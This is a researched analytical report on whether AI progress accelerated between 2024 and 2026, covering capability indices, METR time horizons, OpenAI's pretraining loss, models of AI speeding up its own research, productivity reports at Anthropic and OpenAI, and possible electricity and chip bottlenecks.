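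Real companies were approaching this point by autumn 2025. Epoch AI's researchers told the publication Transformer that spending on training after pretraining had grown so much that it probably couldn't keep growing at the same rate "for much more than a year". Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, had predicted that pretraining would become worthwhile again once the easy gains from reasoning ran out. OpenAI's loss did start falling again with GPT-5.3, so AI as a whole need not slow when one burst ends if another input takes over in time.

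Compute has also grown in bursts of this kind, as when developers switched to graphics chips and when they lengthened runs from two weeks to three months. Another burst is under way as the leading companies take a growing share of the world's AI chips. OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If its share rose to 50%, its compute would grow about fourfold on top of the growth in the world's supply. After that, it could at most double its share, and then its compute could grow only as fast as the world's supply.

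## Did AI progress speed up between 2024 and 2026?

AI progress sped up by most measures that cover these years. The best models' capability scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, as companies turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in early 2026. The size of these changes is harder to determine. Both followed a slow period, which makes the later pace look more unusual than it was, and by 2026 some of the tests were becoming too easy for the best models.

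### The change of pace in 2024

Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index rose 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. In a later analysis, Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year on the index since OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024, while the best non-reasoning models gained 6. At five points per doubling of the time horizon, the horizon doubles about every 4 months for reasoning models and every 10 months for the others.

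How much progress sped up depends on which earlier period we use for comparison. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, roughly 7 points more than GPT-3.5 a year earlier. Fourteen months later the best score was only 129. The acceleration looks large compared with those fourteen months alone, but smaller if we also include the year before. Early scores are also less precise. Epoch AI's 90% interval is 121 to 130 for GPT-4 and 145 to 148.5 for o3, two years later.

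Reasoning may not explain the whole change either. The best non-reasoning models gained almost 9 points in the nine and a half months between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, far more than in the previous year. Epoch AI notes that developers also started using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer within the same few months.

Epoch AI's scores show no sign of a second break among models released up to the summer of 2026. The frontier rose by 14.8 points a year from the first reasoning models to GPT-5, and by 14.9 a year from GPT-5 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026. But given the uncertainty in Claude Fable 5's score alone, the second rate could be anywhere from 11 to 19 points a year, so these data couldn't reveal a moderate speed-up.

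The steady trend also combines companies that sped up at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of comments that began in 2024, the blogger argues that the 2024 break reflected a speedup at OpenAI. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled, and its models pulled ahead of everyone else's, so for a while its trend was the frontier trend. The blogger dates the doubling of Anthropic's rate to late 2025. Epoch AI's scores fit this account. Anthropic's best model improved by about 12 points a year between July 2023 and September 2025, then by about 22 a year until Claude Fable 5.

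nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning as OpenAI, only later. If so, each company sped up once, and the frontier isn't moving at four times its old rate. That is plausible, but Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, and its rate of progress didn't double until about seven months later.

### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

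Anyone who looks for a trend break in old data will probably find one, because two lines always fit at least as well as one. So in April 2026, Epoch AI tested how well eight curves predicted later data.

| Curve | What it assumes about progress |
|---|---|
| Linear | The rate never changes |
| Reasoning split | Reasoning models and other models follow separate straight lines |
| Piecewise linear | The rate changes once, if the data justify a break |
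| Log-augmented linear | The rate rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | The rate rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | The rate rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | The rate rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | The rate becomes infinite on a particular date |

The researchers applied these curves to four measures: the capability index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from the coding benchmark WeirdML. Their method, expanding-window validation, imitates a forecaster who gets new data as time passes:

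1. Fit each curve to the models that came out before a cut-off date, which was June 2024 for the capability index.
2. Use the curve to predict later scores, and measure the errors. The researchers chose the errors over the next six months as their main test.
3. Add the next observation to the data and repeat.
4. Average the errors for each curve, then check whether leaving out a little of the data would change which curve comes first.

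They also prepared the data in four ways, partly because an industry that releases models more often can appear to progress faster. The main conclusions were the same each time.

Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures, and the reasoning split predicted all three best. In this curve, reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the test is much better evidence that progress sped up than of the exact rate. The reasoning split also relied on hindsight that no forecaster could have had in early 2024, because the researchers already knew that reasoning models would arrive and matter.

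WeirdML was the exception: a single straight line fitted its scores best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies haven't concentrated their reinforcement learning on that kind of work, which may explain the steady trend. But the data cover only about a year of models released before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a break in the trend.

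The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Reinforcement learning works well for both, and Epoch AI warns that AI progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. The three measures are also not independent, since they cover many of the same models and similar skills. If benchmarks of this kind exaggerate recent progress, all three will.

The index's arbitrary scale is another reason to doubt that progress sped up. In Epoch AI's two series, the best model without reasoning scored about 138 and the reasoning models started at about 137, so nearly all of the reasoning models' gains are above the other series' highest score. If points are easier to gain in that range, progress will seem to have sped up even if it hasn't. The initial jump is less open to this doubt. In December 2024, o1 scored 143 and the best model without reasoning scored 135,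 and o1 would still score higher if Epoch AI stretched the scale.

### From seven months to three and a half

Time horizons have a more natural unit, the hour of human work. METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. It noted that the doubling time might have been three to five months since 2024, but it had only six models to base this on. *METR Time Horizons* reports that a later update with more models confirmed the speedup and put the doubling time at about three and a half months.

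*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Lee (2026), lists the horizons of five well-known models. The table adds the doubling time between each model and the one before it, using Epoch AI's date for GPT-3.5.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Doubling time since previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 30 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 4 months |
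| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.4 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.5 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

As with the capability index, progress was fairly quick up to GPT-4, slow for more than a year and then quick again. The recent pace is clearly faster than METR's long-run average but only slightly faster than the pace between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

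The estimate in the last row is very uncertain. To estimate a horizon, METR fits a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. If the model can do most of the longest tasks, the crossing point is near or beyond the end of the data, and a few lucky successes can move it a long way. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours. The doubling time since GPT-5 would be about eight months at the low end, which is slower than the original trend, and about six weeks at the high end. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artefact. The change in trend in 2024 is more certain, because METR's tasks were still hard enough to measure the models of that time.

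METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), described the relevant abilities as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. So three and a half months is still the best estimate of the doubling time, but it covers models from 2024 and 2025, not the newest ones.

### What critics of the time horizon get right

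The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, objects that success half the time is a low bar. Responding to a horizon of about 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, he points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the horizon at 80% success is much shorter. This is a good reason not to trust such a model with 16 hours of work, but it is a weaker objection to the speed-up, because the 80% horizon has improved at a similar rate. The two horizons would grow at different rates only if models got better at long tasks without becoming more reliable.

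Marcus also cites a chart by the writer Ramez Naam, in which Mythos is close to the existing trend on the broader capability index. That is evidence against a sudden leap in the spring of 2026. But that trend had already become about twice as steep in 2024, so a model on it can still be part of an acceleration.

Witkin makes the fullest criticism in *Against the METR graph*, and thinks the measure provides almost no substantive information. The human times come from a small number of people, whom Witkin considers a biased sample of METR's own peers. The tasks are also unrealistic, as METR acknowledges. A computer can score all of them, none involves working or competing with anyone else, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes.

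The biased sample affects the estimated length of the time horizons more than their estimated growth rate. Suppose METR's testers took twice as long as typical engineers would. Every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would still be right. Even if the error grew steadily with the length of the task, it would change the old and new doubling times by the same proportion. The error could create a false acceleration only if it got abruptly worse at the task lengths that recent models have reached. That is possible, since it is hard to find many people willing to spend a day or more on a test.

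The unrealistic tasks are a more serious problem. Much real work depends on other people, has goals that change and leaves room for disagreement about whether the result is good. Models may be improving more slowly at that kind of work. The time horizon is good evidence that AI progress sped up on self-contained technical tasks with checkable answers, where Epoch AI's evidence is also strongest.

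### The sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining loss doesn't depend on any choice of tasks. GPT-3.5 had a loss of 0.99 on OpenAI's own code. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, this means the model gave the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 37%. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 corresponds to about 40%. The model that began solving open problems in mathematics had a loss of 0.76, which corresponds to about 47%.

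OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR. Leaving out OpenAI's unreleased internal model, they found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

These figures do show an acceleration, but "seven times" overstates how unusual 2026 was. Loss had already fallen by 0.08 in about a year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, nearly four times the rate of the first line. It then hardly moved for almost three years, and the first line averages the fast year with the flat ones. Loss fell about twice as quickly in 2026 as in that fast year.

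The flat period was long. According to thezvi, GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, released fourteen months earlier. Most of the improvement therefore came from a few models over a few months, so the slope of the second line could change a lot as new models arrive.

### Why scaling laws pointed to a slowdown

A forecaster who relied on scaling laws would have expected loss to fall more and more slowly. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, explains that loss falls as a power law as compute grows. In simplified form,

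loss = *E* + *k*/*C*^*γ*,

where *C* is effective compute, *E* is again the lowest possible loss, and *k* and *γ* are constants.

With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, *γ* is about 0.18. When compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the loss above *E* shrinks by about 22% each year. If the loss starts at 0.90 and *E* is 0.50, the loss falls by 0.09 in the first year, 0.07 in the second and 0.05 in the third. For the loss to fall by more each year, effective compute must grow by a larger factor each year than it did the year before.

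Nobody knows *E* for OpenAI's code, so the table uses two possible values. For each, it shows how fast effective compute would have to grow each year to produce the changes in loss. The first two result columns start from a loss of 0.90, and the last covers the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 over about three and a half years.

| Lowest possible loss | At the old pace | At the new pace | Average since GPT-4 |
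|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4-fold | 16-fold | 2.1-fold |
| 0.6 | 1.5-fold | 61-fold | 2.9-fold |

If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 2.8-fold, effective compute grows more than elevenfold a year. The new pace is faster than that, but the old pace was so much slower that the average since GPT-4 is well below elevenfold, even with the burst of 2026 included. Using the slower decline in loss that Gundlach and colleagues measured would raise the averages to between fourfold and eightfold, still below elevenfold. These figures are rough because the constants come from other models and other text, but they suggest that OpenAI's pretraining was catching up in 2026 after falling far behind.

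gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, reaches a similar conclusion from public reports. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this reading, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of accumulated ideas at once, and then used the chips it had bought in the meantime for a series of larger runs. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely right, but thinks any other explanation has to do better.

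Pachocki similarly attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute, and only a smaller part to automation. If he and gw are right, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up its backlog of ideas and its spare chips.

### Could the fall in loss be an artefact?

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how the company measured it. Recent models train on more code than older ones did, so they may predict OpenAI's code much better without being much better in general.

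In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tested part of this objection on 19 reasoning models that anyone can download. He measured how well their base models predicted web pages, code and miscellaneous text written after the models' training data ended. The losses on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated, and his main results were almost the same whichever he used. This makes Ord's explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because Ivanov's models all date from January 2025 or later and none is among the 13 on OpenAI's curve.

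OpenAI also admits that its sample of code is small. The differences between models are still more reliable than any single score, because every model predicts the same text and unusually hard passages raise the loss of all of them. But a small sample can be unrepresentative, for instance if newer models have learned the particular programming style it contains.

A third problem affects the flat part of the curve. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict because each contains more text. If the new tokens were 5% longer on average, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of about 0.955 instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would then mean more progress than the curve shows, and the contrast with 2026 would be smaller. The change can't explain the fall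 in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

Microsoft has since tested one of its own base models, MAI-2, on OpenAI's code with the same tokenizer. MAI-2's loss was 0.819, about the same as that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026. This similarity would be surprising if the low losses came only from something peculiar to OpenAI's training data.

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in December 2026, which also falls over time. Anthropic uses different text, so only the shape of its curve can be compared with OpenAI's. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses and came out while OpenAI's curve was flat. This only weakly supports an industry-wide lull in pretraining, because Sonnet was Anthropic's mid-sized model and a company can improve its largest model without changing the smaller ones.

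### Does lower loss mean faster progress?

Ivanov's study also estimates how much progress is not captured by loss. He modelled each system's score on the capability index as a function of its base model's loss and its release date. Among systems whose base models had the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable reasoning models as a whole. About half of those models' progress (range 35% to 75%) therefore came from something other than lower loss, mainly better training after pretraining.

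If the same holds for the leading companies, a sevenfold change in how fast loss falls should produce a much smaller change in how fast capabilities improve. The public scores so far are consistent with this. At the end of November 2026, Ivanov gave Epoch AI's estimate for the whole frontier as 16.6 points a year, compared with the 14 that Epoch AI reported earlier. Part of this modest rise could come from a different choice of models.

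Scores for released models may miss some of the latest change, because companies now hold back stronger ones. When METR included Anthropic's unreleased models, it estimated that the company's capabilities had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (range roughly 1.3 to 3), according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders can't fully check that estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

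## Is AI now speeding up its own development?

AI is speeding up its own development at Anthropic and probably at OpenAI. The gain seems much smaller than employees report and is probably not yet large enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips.

AI can speed up its own development without causing self-sustaining acceleration. If coding assistants made every researcher twice as fast and then stopped improving, AI progress would speed up once. It would keep speeding up only if research feedback, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, outweighed the growing difficulty of further improvements.

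### When AI does the research

The idea equation that economists use for whole economies can show how strong the loop has to be:

d*A*/d*t* = *S*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*).

Here *A* is the efficiency of AI software and *S* is research effort. The number *λ* shows how much extra effort helps, and *β* shows how quickly proportional improvements get harder. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *S* grows in proportion to *A*. Putting *A* in the place of *S* gives

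d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1+*λ*−*β*).

Dividing by *A* gives a growth rate of *A*^(*λ*−*β*). Each time *A* doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(*λ*−*β*), so the next doubling takes 2^(*β*−*λ*) times as long as the last. The table starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, which *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives as the current pace for training efficiency.

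| *λ* | *β* | *λ*/*β* | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 11% longer | 11.5 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | the same | 4.5 months |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 2.4 months |
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.4 | 24% shorter | 12 days |

Progress accelerates if *λ*/*β* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. In the third row, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 67 months. That is impossible in reality, so the model must fail before then, perhaps because the software nears the best possible. In the last row, progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

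With a ratio below 1, the loop can't keep itself going, but progress can still be dramatic before it fades. Suppose AI suddenly multiplies the research workforce by 100, with the values in the first row. Growth is five times as fast at first, then slows to today's pace over nearly three years. By then efficiency has risen about 46,000-fold, compared with about 160-fold if growth had stayed at today's pace throughout.

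### How strong is the loop?

Estimates of *λ*/*β* fall on both sides of 1. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that past gains in AI software suggest the loop could overcome the rising difficulty of research. The last row of the table uses averages of Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI. But in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they warn that such estimates rest on weak data and a model that may not fit.

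*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates *λ*/*β* by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, which works if progress has been steady. The paper assumes that efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year, which makes the ratio 1.

That result depends heavily on the estimate of efficiency growth, and published estimates differ widely. If research effort still grows threefold a year, the ratio is 0.8 when efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year and 2.1 when it grows tenfold, the highest estimate cited. Research effort is just as uncertain, because nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their spending between staff and chips.

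People still do much of the research, so Cunningham and colleagues also need to know how much better AI helps them. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Progress sustains itself if

*λ*/*β* × (rise in research effort per point) × (points per unit of efficiency growth) > 1.

The last factor is about 6.5, so a 2.7-fold rise in efficiency adds about 6.5 points. If *λ*/*β* is 1, each extra point must raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

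To see how close AI companies are to the threshold, the economists compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By the time of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold productivity gain, or about 9% per point. The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and reaching the threshold would have taken a nearly twelvefold gain.

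This is reasonable evidence that the loop was not sustaining itself on average over those 16 points, but weaker evidence about the present. If the last four points took the gain from twofold to fourfold, for example, the recent return would be 17% per point, above the threshold. If *λ*/*β* were 2.1 instead of 1, the threshold would drop to 7%. In a METR note on the paper (July 2026), Whitfill and Tom Cunningham call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

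Feedback loops can also stall when AI helps with only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the small programs that carry out a chip's basic calculations. If kernels run at 50% of their maximum efficiency, AI can at most double their efficiency. Progress would speed up while AI fixed what it was good at fixing, then slow down until it learned to fix the rest. Similarly, in the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), cheaper AI and more capable AI must each give a large enough return to sustain the loop. If AI researchers lack a necessary ability, a company can't make up for it by running more copies of them.

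### Can AI researchers replace chips?

Testing an idea about how to train AI usually requires a training run, which takes chips. The simple model leaves this out and assumes that AI researchers can make discoveries without more chips. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute in 2024 on final training runs and most of the rest on experiments. If the company had ten times as many researchers and the same chips, many of them would be waiting to run their experiments.

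Whitfill and Cheryl Wu worked out what this does to the loop in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The answer depends on *σ*, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily research labour can replace compute. In the notation used here, there are three cases:

- If *σ* is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute. Progress accelerates if *λ* > *β*, as in the simple model.
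- If *σ* is exactly 1, progress accelerates if (1−*γ*)*λ* > *β*, where *γ* is the weight of compute in research.
- If *σ* is below 1, compute eventually limits research however many AI researchers there are. Progress then accelerates only if *β* is negative, meaning that proportional improvements get easier over time. But if that were true, a fixed number of human researchers could already have set off an explosion.

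In the third row of the table, each doubling was 7% shorter than the last. If *σ* is 1 and compute has a weight of one half, each doubling is instead 15% longer. Progress slows down at any weight above one sixth. With the more optimistic values in the last row, doublings keep getting shorter only if the weight is below about 28%. Companies' budgets suggest that the real weight is higher, since staff account for only about a third of the cost of developing a model in one estimate.

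Whitfill and Wu tried to measure *σ* from how companies responded to changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but the results were inconclusive. Good AI researchers could make up for limited compute by choosing more informative experiments, running them on smaller models and catching mistakes before they waste compute. But small experiments could easily miss improvements that help mainly in large training runs, a problem that Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* identifies as a compute bottleneck.

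The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether AI can progress much faster than the supply of chips grows.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best direct evidence comes from METR, whose staff studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of efficiency gains in pretraining and reinforcement learning, and figures on training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 key employees, according to the extracts thezvi quotes.

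METR used Anthropic's version of the capability index to estimate a 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026 affect the result. Anthropic had earlier reported a 1.7-fold speed-up. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says its figure is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic hasn't released.

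METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, but stresses that this number is very uncertain. If the 80% applies to the extra 0.9 in the 1.9, AI accounts for about 0.7, and without it Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. On this reading, AI, which barely helped engineers at the start of 2025, now makes the company's progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

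The timing complicates this explanation, because Anthropic's pace picked up in late 2025, when METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role. One possible cause, suggested by the blogger nostalgebraist, is a delayed boost from large-scale reinforcement learning. For AI to account for most of the speed-up a year later, those other causes must have faded while AI's contribution grew. That could well have happened, but public benchmark scores can't show whether it did, because they would look the same whatever the cause.

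Anthropic's redactions to the roughly 100-page report removed most of the evidence that could settle the matter. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He also writes that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but "it's hard to say exactly how much".

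Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment. One reason to take it seriously is that the private evidence changed the minds of METR's team, who had not expected a substantial acceleration. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said it did not yet believe that AI was doubling the speed of its research (Benzinga, 2026). METR found that Anthropic had been too cautious in that report, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

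But METR says it might be overestimating the speed-up, because the index mostly covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. METR might instead be underestimating the speed-up, because some growth rates had recently risen again.

People still direct the work. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, although METR saw signs that AI working alone would soon matter more.

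### OpenAI's different account

At OpenAI, by contrast, Pachocki credits automation with only a smaller part of the fall in pretraining loss in 2026. But he adds in a footnote to the company's post that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

The two accounts are compatible. Pachocki is explaining pretraining loss, while METR's index also reflects reinforcement learning and the rest of post-training. Companies also make decisions and purchases for a large pretraining run long before it starts, so help from AI in 2026 would take time to affect it. Both accounts are hard to check because Pachocki gives no breakdown and Anthropic removed METR's breakdown.

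OpenAI's researchers use far more AI than they used to. The company reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. At 250 working days a year, that would be about $150,000 per researcher. But these figures measure what the company spends on AI, not how much faster its research goes.

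### Why productivity reports overstate the speed-up

Employees' estimates are far higher than METR's. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers.

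People are bad at judging how long a task would have taken without AI. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers did some tasks with AI and others without. They thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. In February 2026 METR reported that programmers were probably getting a real speed-up by then. It could not measure how much, because the follow-up had attracted an unrepresentative group and some programmers were running several agents at once. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR also criticised an earlier survey of the company's staff for its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

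Even an accurate answer can mislead, because it may apply to only part of the job. Suppose a researcher spends 40% of the week writing code, and AI makes that part ten times as fast. The old week's work now takes 64% of a week, so the researcher is only about 1.6 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes a true fourfold gain as one where Anthropic would be just as happy to lose AI completely if every technical employee could instead do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood Research considers a gain that large very unlikely.

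Counts of code have the same problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, argues that the increase still implies each researcher gets more than twice as much done. For instance, if a researcher's output grows with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times the code doubles the output. But Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. AI tends to make it easy to write code that nobody would have bothered with before.

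Much of the extra productivity does not turn into faster progress. If the 12-fold figure is correct and labour has a weight of one third in research effort, with compute making up the rest, research effort rises 2.3-fold. If *λ* is 0.6, progress becomes about 1.6 times as fast. This matches the effect implied by METR's 80%, partly by luck, since both weights are only plausible guesses. But it does show that the staff's enormous figures and METR's modest one could both be true of the same company.

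Improvements to single pieces of software shrink in a similar way. Anthropic asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent*. That is impressive progress on the test, but experts have already spent years working on real training code. When Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system sped up an important kernel in Gemini's training by 23%, the total training time fell by 1%. The kernel must have taken only about 5% of the training time, so even cutting its running time to zero would have saved no more than that.

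### What public records show

If AI is making research faster, records of discoveries outside AI companies might show it too. In METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026), Cunningham and Nate Rush checked whether the trend in discoveries changed slope around January 2026. They counted all discoveries, whether or not anyone credited AI, because announcements of AI successes don't show whether the total is rising.

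Software vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers can exploit, gave the clearest result. The table's last column scales the partial 2026 counts up to a full year.

| Software | Disclosed in 2025 | Disclosed in 2026 | Yearly pace compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11-fold |
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8-fold |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8-fold |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5-fold |

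AI clearly found many of the 39 flaws in OpenSSL, and Cunningham and Rush could confirm that it found 18 of them. At Microsoft, only 26 of the 1,927 flaws are marked as involving AI, though people often don't record which tools they used. Serious flaws generally increased less than minor ones. In the first half of 2026, the number of disclosed flaws grew by 45%, but the number that attackers are known to have used grew by only 10%.

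The authors found that progress in mathematics had probably sped up, though this was hard to measure. Monthly preprints in combinatorics almost doubled between January and July 2026, but a preprint can contain very little new mathematics. Solutions to well-known problems are better evidence. By August, AI had helped settle three problems from established lists, including the Jacobian conjecture, which was on Stephen Smale's 1998 list of problems for the next century.

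Records for algorithms are the most relevant to AI's own development, and Cunningham and Rush found no clear acceleration in them. The NanoGPT speedrun is the closest to what AI companies do. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time on fixed hardware. Training time has fallen about 700-fold since 2019, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. Only five of the contributions are credited to AI, and they account for a fairly small part of the total speedup. Progress almost stopped between January and August 2025 and has been regular since September. Some of that revival may come from AI use that contestants didn't mention, but the record is too uneven to tell.

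The other records are flatter:

- **Image recognition.** An AI system from the company Hiverge cut the record time for training a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, by about 23%. Earlier human records include improvements just as large.
- **Chess.** The program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year from better software since 2013. A language model has written one accepted improvement, which made the program 0.6% faster.
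- **Solvers.** Gurobi, a program that companies use for problems such as scheduling, became 13% faster in its 2024 release and 0.6% faster in its 2025 release. Programs of this kind once doubled in speed every year.

This is surprising because researchers had reported in January that a simple AI system beat the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried, at trivial cost.

Cunningham and Rush suggest several reasons for the difference between fields. People may have spent far more on using AI to find vulnerabilities. Anthropic alone promised up to $100 million in free use of its model for finding and fixing them, and nobody has made a comparable effort to improve Stockfish. Some problems may also suit language models better than others. A large program that few people have examined closely probably contains many flaws for AI to find, whereas thousands of people have already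 worked for years on chess engines. Easy checking can't explain the difference by itself, because a faster NanoGPT run is about as easy to check as a security flaw.

The data could also be too sparse to show an acceleration. Gurobi publishes one release a year, so any large gain from AI in 2026 had not yet appeared. If a record improves only a few times a year, a doubling of that pace would be hard to notice within eight months.

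Secrecy is a likely explanation for AI's own algorithms, though not for chess. A company that finds a cheaper way to train models has a strong incentive to keep it secret. OpenAI did report that GPT-5.6 Sol had launched and monitored a training process that made the company's models generate text over 15% more efficiently. Outsiders may also lack the tools to make similar discoveries, because Anthropic limits how much the public version of Claude Fable 5 will help develop frontier language models. Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun could therefore see little acceleration even if AI were speeding up the same kind of research inside Anthropic.

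## What could slow AI down without a disaster?

Using AI for AI research can speed up progress only while developers have enough electricity, chips, money, data and ideas. According to thezvi, METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop progress from accelerating further, though Anthropic redacted the analysis. A shortage could still come later, or companies or governments could slow AI down on purpose.

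### Electricity and chips

The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that they would use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase. Those facilities would therefore need about 44 gigawatts of extra power around the clock, roughly the output of 44 large nuclear reactors.

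Even the IEA's projection would mean a slowdown for AI, because the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If AI facilities used 100 terawatt-hours in 2025 and chips do 40% more work per unit of electricity each year, then under that projection AI's electricity use would grow by 37% a year and its computing capacity would grow about 1.9-fold a year.

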